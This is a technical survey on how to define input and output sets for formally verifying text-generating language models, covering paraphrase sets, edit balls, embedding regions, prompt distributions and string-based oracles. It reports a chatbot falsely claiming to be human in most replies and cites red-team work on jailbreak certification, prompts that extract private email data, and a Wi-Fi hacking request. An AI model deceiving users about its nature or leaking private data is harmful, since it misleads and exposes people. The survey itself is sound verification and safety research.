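# Defining sets of inputs and outputs by meaning for the verification of text-generating language models

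## What must be specified before a text generator can be verified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. Engineers have long applied it to hardware, software and network protocols, and more recently to neural networks, which compute their outputs through layers of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training. Verification covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried, whereas testing covers only a sample.

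A verification problem has three parts: a model $f$, an input set $X$ and an output set $Y$. The claim to prove is

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y,$$

or in words, every input in $X$ leads to an output in $Y$. The same triple organises the field's annual contest between verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define a contest problem as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, the property fails, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network. It may also run out of time and settle nothing.

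For images, the input and output sets are usually easy to write down. One of the contest's benchmarks takes a small photograph, lets every colour value change by up to 1/255, and requires the label to stay correct. For text, people care about sets defined by meaning, such as all the ways of asking a question or all the answers that amount to yes. Neither set has an obvious boundary, and a proof about poorly chosen sets is of little use.

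### A classifier and a chatbot

The question "are you a robot?" is a good first case because it matters legally. In 2018 California passed a bill against bots that deceive people into thinking they are human in order to make a sale or sway a vote, and EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. To help designers comply, *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) collects over 2,500 phrasings of the question and about as many near misses, such as "Do you know about robotics?".

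Suppose a classifier reads each incoming message and labels it positive if the system ought to reply that it is not human. The model is the classifier, the input set is every way of asking whether the system is human, and the output set is the single label "positive". The input set is harder to define than the output set, which needs no interpretation. Gros and colleagues wrote a grammar that can produce more than 100,000 different strings, and still had to make debatable decisions about borderline cases. They count "are you a nice person?" as asking the question, label "are you a nice robot?" ambiguous, and exclude "do you have feelings?" because a plain statement of non-human identity would not answer it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, later turned the dataset into a verification problem and moved the ambiguous messages into the positive class as a precaution.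 The two groups therefore defined different input sets from the same sentences, and a proof for one does not automatically hold for the other.

If a chatbot that has to answer the question replaces the classifier, the input set stays the same but the output becomes free text. In January 2021, Gros and colleagues put 100 phrasings of the question to Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant and two configurations of a research chatbot called Blender, then sorted the replies by hand. Those systems are now out of date, but the problem of sorting replies remains. Some replies clearly stated that the speaker was an AI. Alexa sometimes compared itself to the aurora borealis, which no human would do, but didn't say what it was. Google Assistant often gave evasive replies that were recognisably robotic. Blender claimed to be human in 70 of 100 replies in its default configuration. When its instructions described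 it as a chatbot, 25 of its replies both affirmed and denied being human.

Whoever specifies the output set must decide whether the aurora reply belongs in it, because a verifier cannot. Gros and colleagues call the reply an unclear confirmation and argue for something plainer. They had also guessed that a complete answer would name the system's maker and purpose, but the people who rated replies in their survey showed no clear preference for those additions over a bare "I am a chatbot", except that they found the bare version less friendly. On that evidence, an output set that requires only a clear confirmation is defensible.

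### A generator defines a distribution over responses

The formula $f(x) \in Y$ assumes that each input gives one output, but text generators can usually give different outputs for the same input. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Given a prompt, it assigns each token in $V$ a probability of coming next. The system draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

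Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a verifier built for such models, give the probability that a model $M$ answers the prompt $p$ with the particular response $s = t_1 t_2 \cdots t_n$ as a product over its tokens:

$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid p\, t_1 \cdots t_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and everything generated before it. Adding up the responses that lie in the output set gives the probability of an acceptable response,

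$$P(p) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{C}} \mu_p(s)\, \mathbf{1}[s \in Y],$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ contains all complete responses and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[s \in Y]$ equals 1 if $s$ is in $Y$ and 0 otherwise. In BEAVER an oracle, a fixed procedure that reads a response and returns a verdict, decides membership.

In an invented example, a model is asked whether it is a robot. It starts with "Yes" with probability 0.7 and then stops with probability 0.9, so the complete response "Yes" has probability 0.63. It starts with "No" with probability 0.2 and then stops with probability 0.5, so "No" has probability 0.10. If $Y$ contains "Yes" and excludes "No", then $P(p)$ is between 0.63 and 0.90. The remaining 0.27 is spread over longer responses, each of which must be classified as inside or outside $Y$. The number of these responses grows exponentially with length, so verifiers of this kind compute bounds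 on $P(p)$ and rarely its exact value.

Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so under unrestricted sampling, almost no interesting $Y$ contains every possible response. A guarantee can instead cover a deterministic model that always takes the most probable token, or it can require $P(p) \ge \tau$ for every prompt in the input set, with a threshold $\tau$ such as 0.99. Either way, the rule for choosing tokens becomes part of the model in the triple. The formulas above use the model's raw probabilities, which corresponds to a sampling temperature of 1. Changing the temperature changes the response distribution, so a certificate (the proved statement) for one temperature does not carry over to another.

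An output set containing exactly one string can be specified without any judgement about meaning, but for most purposes it is too strict to be worth proving anything about. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with attackers who tamper with training data, distinguishes "stability", which means that no token of the response changes, from "validity", which means that the attacker cannot bring about a targeted harmful output. Stability allows only one string, so it treats a harmless change of wording as a failure. One early substitution can also change the rest of the response, since each token alters the probabilities of all later ones.

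### Text is discrete, and most verifiers work on continuous regions

Specifying the inputs is also difficult. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries to the contest's verifiers. A query consists of arithmetic conditions on the numbers that enter and leave a network, for instance that the first input lies between 0 and 1 and that one output exceeds another. VNN-LIB has no expression for "asks whether the speaker is human", so someone has to turn the text into numbers first.

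An encoder is a function $E: \mathbb{S} \to \mathbb{R}^m$ that maps any string to a vector of $m$ numbers, called the string's embedding. Encoders are usually neural networks trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues put a small classifier $N$ after the encoder, so the whole system is the composition $N \circ E$, which encodes a sentence and then classifies its embedding.

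If the model is deterministic and the input set is a finite list of sentences, one can check it without a verifier by running the model on each sentence. A region in $\mathbb{R}^m$ can cover more, because it contains infinitely many points, perhaps including the embeddings of phrasings that nobody thought to list. Verifiers handle such a region by computing with ranges. If two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, then $2x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 2, and a unit that replaces negative values with zero then gives a result between 0 and 2. Carried through all the layers, such ranges contain every output the network can produce on the region, though they may be too wide to prove the property.

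Ladner and colleagues describe how this works for the robot question in a benchmark called safeNLP. Its makers took each positive sentence and generated variants with typos, altered words and full rephrasings. They encoded the variants as 30-dimensional vectors and took the smallest box containing them. The verifier must show that the classifier, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, labels every point in the box positive. The benchmark has 1,080 such problems across this dataset and a second one of medical questions, and allows 20 seconds for each. Current tools handle problems of this size well. But the proof covers only $N$ on the box, not the encoder or the question of which sentences the box contains.

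The last issue hardly arises for images, because every point in pixel space is an image of some sort. Sentences are discrete, so most points in an embedding space correspond to no sentence, and a sentence with a different meaning can fall inside the box. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

### Acceptable responses and agreeing responses

The output set described so far applies to each response separately, but some requirements compare several responses. For example, a user may want a model to give the same answer however the question is worded, which can't be checked from a single response. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties, or relational properties. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for properties that relate several executions of a system. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes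 an example from computer security, in which any two runs with the same public input must look the same to an outside observer, whatever secret data the program holds.

Let $X$ be a paraphrase set, a finite collection of sentences judged to mean the same, and let $f$ be a deterministic model. Write $a \sim b$ when two responses have the same meaning. The two kinds of requirement are then

$$\text{membership:}\quad \forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in A$$

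$$\text{agreement:}\quad \forall x, x' \in X:\; f(x) \sim f(x').$$

If all the responses in $A$ share one meaning, membership implies agreement. For any two paraphrases $x$ and $x'$, both $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ lie in $A$, so $f(x) \sim f(x')$. Agreement can fail if responses in $A$ differ in meaning. For example, if the question is the capital of Australia and $A$ contains both "Canberra" and "I don't know", a model could satisfy membership while answering one phrasing and declining to answer another.

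Agreement across phrasings does not imply correctness, since a model that answers "Sydney" to every phrasing is consistent but always wrong. Agreement guarantees only that the responses share some meaning, whichever it is. One can therefore check agreement by choosing a reference phrasing $x_0$, letting $A$ be the set of all responses that mean the same as $f(x_0)$, and testing whether the other responses fall in $A$. For twenty paraphrases, this takes 19 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to check every pair. The shortcut requires sameness of meaning to be transitive. If the test only requires responses to be close enough in meaning, the first may be close to the second and the second to the third while the first and third are far apart.

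When responses are random, a weaker form of the implication holds. If each of two paraphrases leads to a response in $A$ with probability at least 0.95, then both responses lie in $A$, and so agree, with probability at least 0.90.

Fixing a reference works for one question at a time, but a claim about all questions has to let both phrasings vary. The same distinction exists for ordinary networks. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast local robustness, where one input varies around a fixed reference, with global robustness, where any two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other must give outputs within $\delta$. Verifiers usually treat global robustness as a problem about two copies of the network and bound the difference between them. Fukuda and colleagues call this area much underexplored, and they tested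 their method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, but not on text. Until this year, users could not express such a problem directly in the standard query language, because its first version allowed only one network with one input and one output. The version that Roy and colleagues describe permits several applications of the same network. It still compares numbers, so "means the same" has to be replaced by a numerical condition.

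A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, each in an original form and three variants. They used ten kinds of alteration, including paraphrase, translation and reordered options. Of 2,014 wrong results, 60% were highly consistent across the variants. Among these, 77.7% repeated the same wrong answer every time; for paraphrases alone, the figure was 68.5%. Calculated from the paper's counts, the error rate was about 6% among highly consistent results and 34% among the rest. Most errors were still in the highly consistent group because it contained nearly nine in ten results. A correct proof that the models' answers agreed would therefore have covered many wrong answers.

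### Two running examples

Consistent refusal is a membership property, requiring that every rewording of a harmful request lead to a response that declines it. The input set depends on when a reworded request is still the same request, which is undefined. A question about how a poison works may come from someone planning to use it or from someone who has just swallowed it, and the two versions may differ by only a few words. The output set depends on what counts as declining, which is also unclear. A reply can open with an apology and then give the instructions, or withhold the main step and supply the others. Checking only that the responses agree would not verify refusal, because a model that complies with every rewording is also consistent.

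A model gives stable factual answers if its answers to equivalent questions agree and are true. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on models that answer a question correctly and then fail on an equivalent paraphrase, which suggests that they may have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. A specification of stable answers must first define which questions are equivalent. "What is the largest city in Australia?" matches "Which Australian city has the most people?" only if "largest" refers to population. The specification must also define when two answers state the same fact. If the question is about Australia's capital, "Canberra, founded in 1913" makes a claim that "Canberra" does not. It must also state whether "probably Canberra" or "I'm not sure" is acceptable. Because answers can agree and still be false, the specification also needs a reference answer from outside the model, with a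 date if the fact can change.

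## How can a set of inputs with the same meaning be defined?

Nobody can list every way of asking a question, so people who define an input set by meaning usually start from one sentence and build a set around it. They can collect paraphrases, allow a limited number of word changes, define a region around the sentence's vectors, or write a random process that generates phrasings. Researchers have tested these methods most thoroughly on classifiers. Some of the difficulties there don't depend on model size, so they also apply to text generators.

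### From a sentence to a verified box

Casadio and colleagues built their boxes for the robot question with ANTONIO, a tool that automates the steps for turning a sentence into a verification problem. Some variants contain typos, such as "Are you a ronot?". Others drop, repeat or reorder words, change the tense of a verb or add a negation. To rephrase whole sentences, the group used language models, including the chatbot Vicuna-13b, which they asked for five versions of each sentence.

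If $v_0, \dots, v_b$ are the embeddings of the sentence and its variants, the box around them runs from the smallest value to the largest in each dimension $j$:

$$H = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^m : \min_i v_{i,j} \le x_j \le \max_i v_{i,j} \text{ for every } j\}.$$

A box is a crude shape because it can include points far from any of the variants. If two variants lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, their box is a square that includes the corner (0, 1). The convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the points, would leave out the empty corners, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the box's axes to follow the directions in which the vectors spread most. In the two-point example, a rotation of 45 degrees shrinks the square to the line between the variants.

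Regions drawn without any variants were either too small to be useful or too large to verify. The group first put a cube around each sentence's vector, extending 0.005 in every direction. A verifier called ERAN proved the right label for 88.67% of the cubes around robot questions and 97.86% of those around medical queries, but the cubes contained only 1.95% and 0.09% of newly generated variants. Cubes ten times as wide contained 38.47% of the robot-question variants, but even a more precise verifier, Marabou, could prove only 1.79% of them. Boxes drawn around word-level variants had about the same volume as the wide cubes but contained 47.67% of the variants, and 11.69% of the boxes were verified. Part of that gain is unsurprising, since the test variants included the same kinds of word change.

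For their main experiment Casadio and colleagues combined typos, word changes and Vicuna's rephrasings, and discarded variants whose vectors pointed too far away from the original's. They also trained the classifier on the hardest points they could find inside the boxes. Their best results were:

| | Robot question | Medical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 3,400 | 989 |
| Boxes verified | 21.89% | 73.47% |
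| Generated variants inside a verified box | 21.65% | 70.6% |
| Verified boxes that also contain a sentence of the wrong class | 3 (0.09% of all boxes) | 0 |

The last row shows what the group call the embedding error. For example, "You a chump", a variant of the insult "Are you a chump?", fell into a robot-question box. The error rate is low partly because it counts all 3,400 boxes. Only about 744 of them verified, and three out of 744 is 0.4%. The measured rate is also a minimum, since the group could test only the 40,270 variants of negative sentences they had generated. A stray sentence in a verified box of robot questions leads to a needless disclosure, but if the box is supposed to contain only safe requests, a dangerous one could pass as verifiably safe.

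Casadio and colleagues use the third row to estimate how many unseen phrasings the verified boxes cover. But in this experiment, they give the same description of the variants that define the boxes and the variants that test them. The share of variants covered also closely follows the share of boxes verified, as one would expect if each box mostly contains variants of its own sentence. We may therefore learn little from the 70.6% about phrasings from other sources.

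The share of verified boxes is also easy to misread. Every box in these experiments requires the label "positive", so a classifier that labelled all messages positive would pass on every box. Training on the boxes moved the classifier partway towards this. Before the group discarded any variants, the training raised the verified share for the robot question from 2.56% to 15.92%, but the proportion of positive labels that were correct on test messages fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. With the largest encoder, that proportion fell from 96.74% to 60.18%, and labelling everything positive would give about 50%. The verified share also depends on the verifier. For the same medical boxes and classifier, four verifiers proved between 29.10% and 88.41% of the boxes, so a box may go unverified only because of the tool's limits.

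### Rephrasings that ask something else

All of this assumes that the variants mean the same as the original. To check, Casadio and colleagues had two people compare 290 variants with their originals, including 100 of Vicuna's rephrasings. The two annotators judged that 78% and 70% of the rephrasings kept their label for the robot question, and 88% and 74% for medical queries. In most of the remaining medical cases, the annotator was unsure, but for the robot question the annotators judged 20% and 24% of the labels to be wrong. They often disagreed about which variants had changed class (their agreement score was 0.29, where 1 is perfect), so part of the problem is that the boundary of the input set is unclear even to people.

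One original sentence combines the supposition that a computer can feel emotions with the question "does that make you a computer or an actual human?". The rephrasing replaces "you" with "it", which turns a question about the speaker into a question about computers in general. Both annotators rated the two sentences as close in meaning but said that the label no longer held. Other rephrasings changed the meaning in ways that would matter to a doctor. Vicuna turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", and added low blood sugar as an explanation to a user's question about headaches after missed meals.

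The embedding error doesn't include these mistakes, because it counts only sentences from the negative class that fall inside a box. The box is built to contain the rephrasings of a positive sentence, even the invalid ones. If each of five rephrasings is valid with probability between 0.70 and 0.88, and the errors are independent, all five are valid only 17% to 53% of the time.

To fix this automatically, the group discarded variants whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's vector. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and a value of 1 means they point the same way. The filter helped verification, but it depends on the encoder, which is the part of the system in doubt. The filter kept 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot question with the smallest encoder and 82% with the largest. With the smallest, it also kept over 99% of the question's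 word-level variants, although these included negations. For the medical queries, the group had excluded negation from the start, because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" may need different labels.

### Why the box does not carry over to a generator

The box surrounds a sentence vector, which a text generator never receives as input. The sentence encoder produces one vector for the whole sentence, which Casadio and colleagues reduce to 30 numbers. A generator reads a prompt as a sequence of token embeddings, one vector per token. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, reads a twelve-token prompt as twelve vectors of 768 numbers each. To use the box as an input set for the generator, one would have to turn each of its points back into a prompt, but because of the embedding gap, most points have no corresponding prompt.

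Casadio and colleagues propose leaving the generator unverified and putting the verified classifier in front of it. If the classifier labels a message as a robot question, the system sends a fixed reply and doesn't pass the message to the generator. This may be enough for a property with one correct response, but it doesn't help when the generator itself has to write the answer.

The other option is to draw a region around the token embeddings and propagate it through the generator, but the computation required rises steeply with size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of the difficulty. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic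 gives a range from −4 to 4, but the sum is $2x_1$, which stays between −2 and 2. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs, and such errors compound over many layers.

More precise verifiers track the dependence by expressing each bound as a linear function of the original inputs. This requires large matrices, which standard implementations store on a single graphics processor together with the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 gigabytes for a network with one hidden layer whose weights take up only 4 gigabytes. Splitting the matrices between two processors halved the peak, but in deeper networks it forced the verifier to return to interval arithmetic for some of the bounds, and with six layers these were off by more than 700. Splitting only the stored weights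 left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39%. These savings help but don't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The pair also tested fully connected and image networks, not language models.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose attention layers add a further problem. These layers compute how much each token should draw on the others by multiplying pairs of vectors, and both vectors vary over the region. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes verification as extremely difficult for this reason. The usual approximations are fast but so loose that the verifier often fails to prove properties that hold.

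Casadio and colleagues put the limit of the best general verifier at tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The deterministic methods for transformers in their survey had handled about a million. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues verified GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and say they know of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. They checked whether the model's most probable next token stays the same throughout a small region around the prompt. It stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates on 45 of 50 prompts, and ahead of the entire vocabulary on 20 of 50. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they bounded only the attention pattern in one layer, which took about 45 minutes per prompt.

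These results are not strict proofs, because part of each end-to-end bound is estimated by sampling points in the region. Zhang and colleagues double this estimate as a safety margin and found no counterexamples when they searched, but a sampled estimate is still not sound. The results also cover only one token. To certify a longer response, the method would have to succeed again after each new token. With a 40% success rate per token, and if successes were independent, it would certify ten tokens in about one of every ten thousand attempts. Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

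### Four kinds of input set for a generator

The options are easy to compare using a question that Casadio and colleagues mention: "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?"

| Input set | Definition | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase set | A list of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_k$ | "Can I drink wine with these painkillers?", if listed | Every phrasing that is not on the list |
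| Edit ball | All prompts that differ from the original in at most $d$ positions | The same question with "water" in place of "wine" | "Can I drink wine with these painkillers?", unless $d$ is large |
| Embedding region | All points within $\varepsilon$ of the original's token embeddings | Vectors close to the original's, nearly all of which match no text | With the small $\varepsilon$ of current proofs, the question with any word replaced |
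| Prompt distribution | A random process $D$ that produces prompts | Whatever $D$ can produce, weighted by how often it does so | Phrasings that $D$ never produces |

### A list of paraphrases

A paraphrase set is the simplest of the four and the only one that people can inspect item by item. If the model always takes the most probable token, one run per prompt is enough to check it on the set, regardless of the model's size and without access to its parameters. The set could hold every string from Gros and colleagues' grammar, since running a model 100,000 times is routine. If the model samples its tokens at random, each prompt needs a probability bound instead.

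The certificate covers only the phrasings on the list. If nobody listed "is this thing a bot or what", the model may well handle it correctly, but there is no proof that it will, and no notion of distance that would let the proof extend to similar phrasings. Making the list longer does not remove invalid paraphrases. If a quarter of the entries ask a different question, requiring the same answer to all of them is a mistake in the specification, and a model could fail the check by answering correctly.

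### All texts within a few word changes

An edit ball replaces the list with a rule. For a prompt $x$ with $n$ tokens,

$$B(x, d) = \{x' : x' \text{ has } n \text{ tokens and differs from } x \text{ in at most } d \text{ positions}\}.$$

The rule can be applied without judging meaning, and it produces huge sets. If the painkiller question has twelve tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, changing one token gives about 600,000 prompts, which a computer could run one by one, but changing two gives about 165 billion.

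The rule is a poor guide to meaning, since the ball can include inputs with different meanings and exclude inputs with similar ones. Replacing "wine" with "water" changes only one word but should change the answer, so a certificate that the generator's answer stays the same throughout the ball would mean the generator is wrong for some inputs. Vicuna rephrased the medical query "Hair loss!" as "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!", which shares no words with the original. It is a poor paraphrase, but it is about the same complaint. Even adding "please" to the front of a prompt can put it outside the ball, because the distance compares words position by position and the addition shifts all the words after it.

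Edit balls remain popular because a method called randomised smoothing can certify them without looking inside the model. The method makes many copies of the prompt, keeps $s$ randomly chosen words in each, hides the rest and asks the model for a label. The label with the most votes is the system's output. Suppose an attacker changes $d$ of the $n$ words. The probability that a random copy keeps none of the changed words is

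$$\rho = \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

In such a copy the original and altered prompts are identical, so the model gives both the same label. The attack can therefore shift each label's share of the vote by at most $1 - \rho$, and the winning label cannot change if it leads by more than $2(1 - \rho)$.

When 6 words of a 20-word prompt are kept, $\rho$ is 0.7 for one changed word, so the winner needs a lead of more than 0.6. For two changed words, $\rho$ drops to 0.48 and the required lead rises to 1.04, which no vote can reach. Keeping only 2 of the 20 words allows up to five changes, provided the model can still identify the user's request from two words.

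In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea, which they call certified semantic smoothing, to whether Llama-3-8B refuses a request. They hide tokens only in the user's message and leave the system's instructions intact, which is a sensible way to define what an attacker can change. They report that, with 70% of the tokens kept, the decision withstands about 14 token changes on average. Their proof doesn't support this result, because it derives the condition above, $2(1-\rho)$, while their theorem and algorithm use the weaker condition $1 - 2\rho$. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to change the outcome of the vote if it changes the model's response. The proved condition would require a lead of 1.4, which is impossible because the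 lead can't exceed 1.

Hiding words also makes prompts hard to read. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead replace the words with synonyms, embed the resulting copies and count only the votes from the largest cluster. The method is meant for cases such as a review that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful", where changing that word to "polite" can flip a model's judgement of the sentiment. Using synonyms brings the copies closer to real paraphrases but weakens the argument for the guarantee. A synonym of the changed word may differ from a synonym of the original word, so a copy of the changed prompt may differ from a copy of the original even when that word has been replaced in both. Wang and colleagues also multiply the possible shift by a stability factor between 0 and 1, and the certificate holds only if they chose that factor correctly. A language model first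 cuts each prompt down to its most important words, so the certified number of changes applies to the shortened text, not to what the user typed.

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) raises a different doubt about smoothing. It tests the method on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. On film reviews, standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates that existing methods had issued. Wang and colleagues blame the routing, since changing a word can send tokens to different sub-networks, and they report no violations once they certify the routes as well. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because the smoothing argument works for any fixed function from text to labels, including a model that routes its tokens. The failures may have another cause, such as how the methods or the attacks treat the vote,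 but they are still a good reason to test certificates by attacking them.

All three methods certify a label because they take a vote, which requires a small number of possible outcomes. Two hundred free-text responses may all be different, so someone must sort them by meaning before counting the votes.

### Regions around the token embeddings

An embedding region allows every number in the prompt's token embeddings to vary slightly. If $z_0$ is the table of embeddings for the original prompt, with one row per token, the region contains every table $z$ whose entries are all within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding entries in $z_0$. A certificate for the region covers infinitely many points, so it sounds much broader than a certificate for a list.

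The region can be far narrower in terms of text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, $\varepsilon$ was between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. By that measure, the only real prompt inside the region is the original. The certificate shows that small numerical disturbances don't change the next token. This may be useful, but someone who can only type text learns nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running the model once. The region would have to be 14 to 33 times as wide to reach the nearest one-token change, and the proofs get harder as it grows.

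A region can be shaped to include chosen texts. Some of the methods that Casadio and colleagues survey list the permitted substitutes for each word and enclose their vectors in a box at each position. With five options at each of 20 positions, the combined region contains 95 trillion texts, and the verifier handles them all at once. Continuous regions are most useful in cases like this, because no one could run a model on so many prompts. But the surveyed classifiers verified this way have only about 100,000 parameters. The list of substitutes also needs the same scrutiny as a list of paraphrases because, as Casadio and colleagues point out, changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another.

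Zhang and colleagues also tried whole paraphrases. They took five with the same number of tokens, averaged their embeddings at each position, and let the region extend from the average towards and away from each paraphrase:

$$Z_t = \Big\{\bar{x}_t + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i \,(x_t^{(i)} - \bar{x}_t) \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1\Big\}.$$

Here $x_t^{(i)}$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$ in paraphrase $i$, and $\bar{x}_t$ is the average over the paraphrases. The region contains all five paraphrases and is up to 3,500 times as wide as the small cubes. The group used it to study attention in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, and did not bound a generator's output over it. The construction also has two limits that more computing power would not remove. Natural paraphrases rarely have the same number of tokens, and even when they do, position 4 may hold "wine"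 in one and "with" in another. The certificate would then have to cover the point halfway between those two embeddings, which has no obvious meaning.

### A distribution over prompts

The fourth approach gives up on covering every prompt. One specifies a distribution $D$, a random process that produces prompts, and asks for

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[f(x) \in Y] \ge q,$$

meaning that a prompt drawn from $D$ leads to an acceptable response with probability at least $q$. Statisticians can estimate this probability from a sample, with a confidence interval, for a model of any size. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for writing such distributions. They argue that methods which look inside the model don't scale, lose precision and need parameters that companies keep private, and that among so many possible prompts some failures are inevitable anyway. In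 their view a bound on how often the model fails is the strongest guarantee that one can realistically obtain for a deployed system.

A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and links contain text. It picks a random part of the graph, inserts the text into a template and sends the result to the model. In one example, the inputs are conversations in which a user keeps asking for harmful information. Each node is a question, links join questions with related meanings, and a random path through the graph becomes a conversation. An embedding-based similarity measure determines the links, so the embedding gap affects this input set too.

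The sampled prompts must be independent. Lumos guarantees this, but a simple script may not. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna for five rephrasings of "Hair loss!" at once, all five were in mock-archaic English, such as "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!", because the model kept to the style it had started with. Treating the five as independent samples would overstate how much of the space of phrasings they cover.

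The guarantee concerns an average. Suppose $D$ picks one of 1,000 paraphrases with equal probability and the model fails on ten of them. The success rate is 99%, so the guarantee holds with $q = 0.99$ even though some paraphrases fail. A success rate of at least $q$ rules out failure on a particular prompt only if $D$ produces that prompt with probability greater than $1 - q$. Each paraphrase here has probability 0.001, so ruling out every failure would require a success rate above 99.9%. Open-ended phrasings are each so improbable that no realistic sample could establish the rate required. Someone who wants the model to fail can find one of the ten bad phrasings and use it every time, even though an ordinary user may seldom meet one.

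An average over prompts can, however, disprove the stronger claim that a model is safe on every prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues defined a distribution of adversarial prompts that try to extract private email information from Qwen-3 (4B), an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each sampled prompt, they used BEAVER to bound the probability of a leak over all possible responses, and then combined the results across prompts. They found, at 95% confidence, that the average chance of a leak is at least 24%. If the average is that high, some prompts must cause leaks at least that often, so the model does not keep the information private on every prompt.

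### The paraphrase generator is part of the specification

Unless people write all the paraphrases by hand, some program $G$ produces them, and the certificate applies to what $G$ produces. $G$ determines which prompts are in a finite set, and for a distribution it also determines how much weight each prompt has. "The model answers every paraphrase of this question correctly" is shorthand for a claim that specifies the language model that wrote the paraphrases, its instruction and sampling settings, and the filter that removed bad ones. Changing any of these changes the claim, even if the question and the model under test stay the same.

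The choice of $G$ can make a property easier or harder to prove. A program that only adds typos produces a small set of inputs on which most models will do well. A program that rewords inputs more freely produces phrasings the first would miss, but more of them will have a different meaning. Filtering involves a similar trade-off, since a strict similarity threshold removes many invalid paraphrases but also removes valid ones with unusual wording, which are the ones most worth testing. The people who write the specification often also want the proof to succeed, so they should commit to $G$ and the filter before they see any results.

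They can also measure how good $G$ is. To estimate how many of its paraphrases are valid, they can have people label a random sample, as Casadio and colleagues did. To find out what $G$ misses, they need phrasings from another source, such as a second language model or real users' messages. For a finite set, they can count how many of these phrasings it already contains. For a distribution, they can run the model being verified on them and compare its failure rate with the certified one. If the model fails much more often on real users' messages, the certificate may still be correct, but $G$ represented those messages poorly.

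## How can a set of acceptable outputs be defined?

People can read through a list of prompts, but a generator has too many possible responses to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per response, the number of possible responses has 470 digits. The set of acceptable outputs therefore has to be defined by a rule, which the oracle applies to each response. Some rules depend only on whether particular words appear, while others require a judgement about meaning. Rules about meaning are usually closer to what people want from a model, but the procedures that apply them make mistakes, and a certificate has to allow for those mistakes.

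### Strings and patterns

The simplest oracle searches the response for fixed text. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, which Python packages they could use to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. They counted a response as harmful if it contained "hashcat", "aircrack-ng" or "scapy". If $B$ is the list of banned strings, the acceptable set is

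$$Y = \{y : \text{no string in } B \text{ occurs in } y\}.$$

Anyone can check whether a response belongs to this set, and a computer can do it in a single pass through the text. The rule can also take some context into account. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a pattern can ban a word except where a particular second word follows it.

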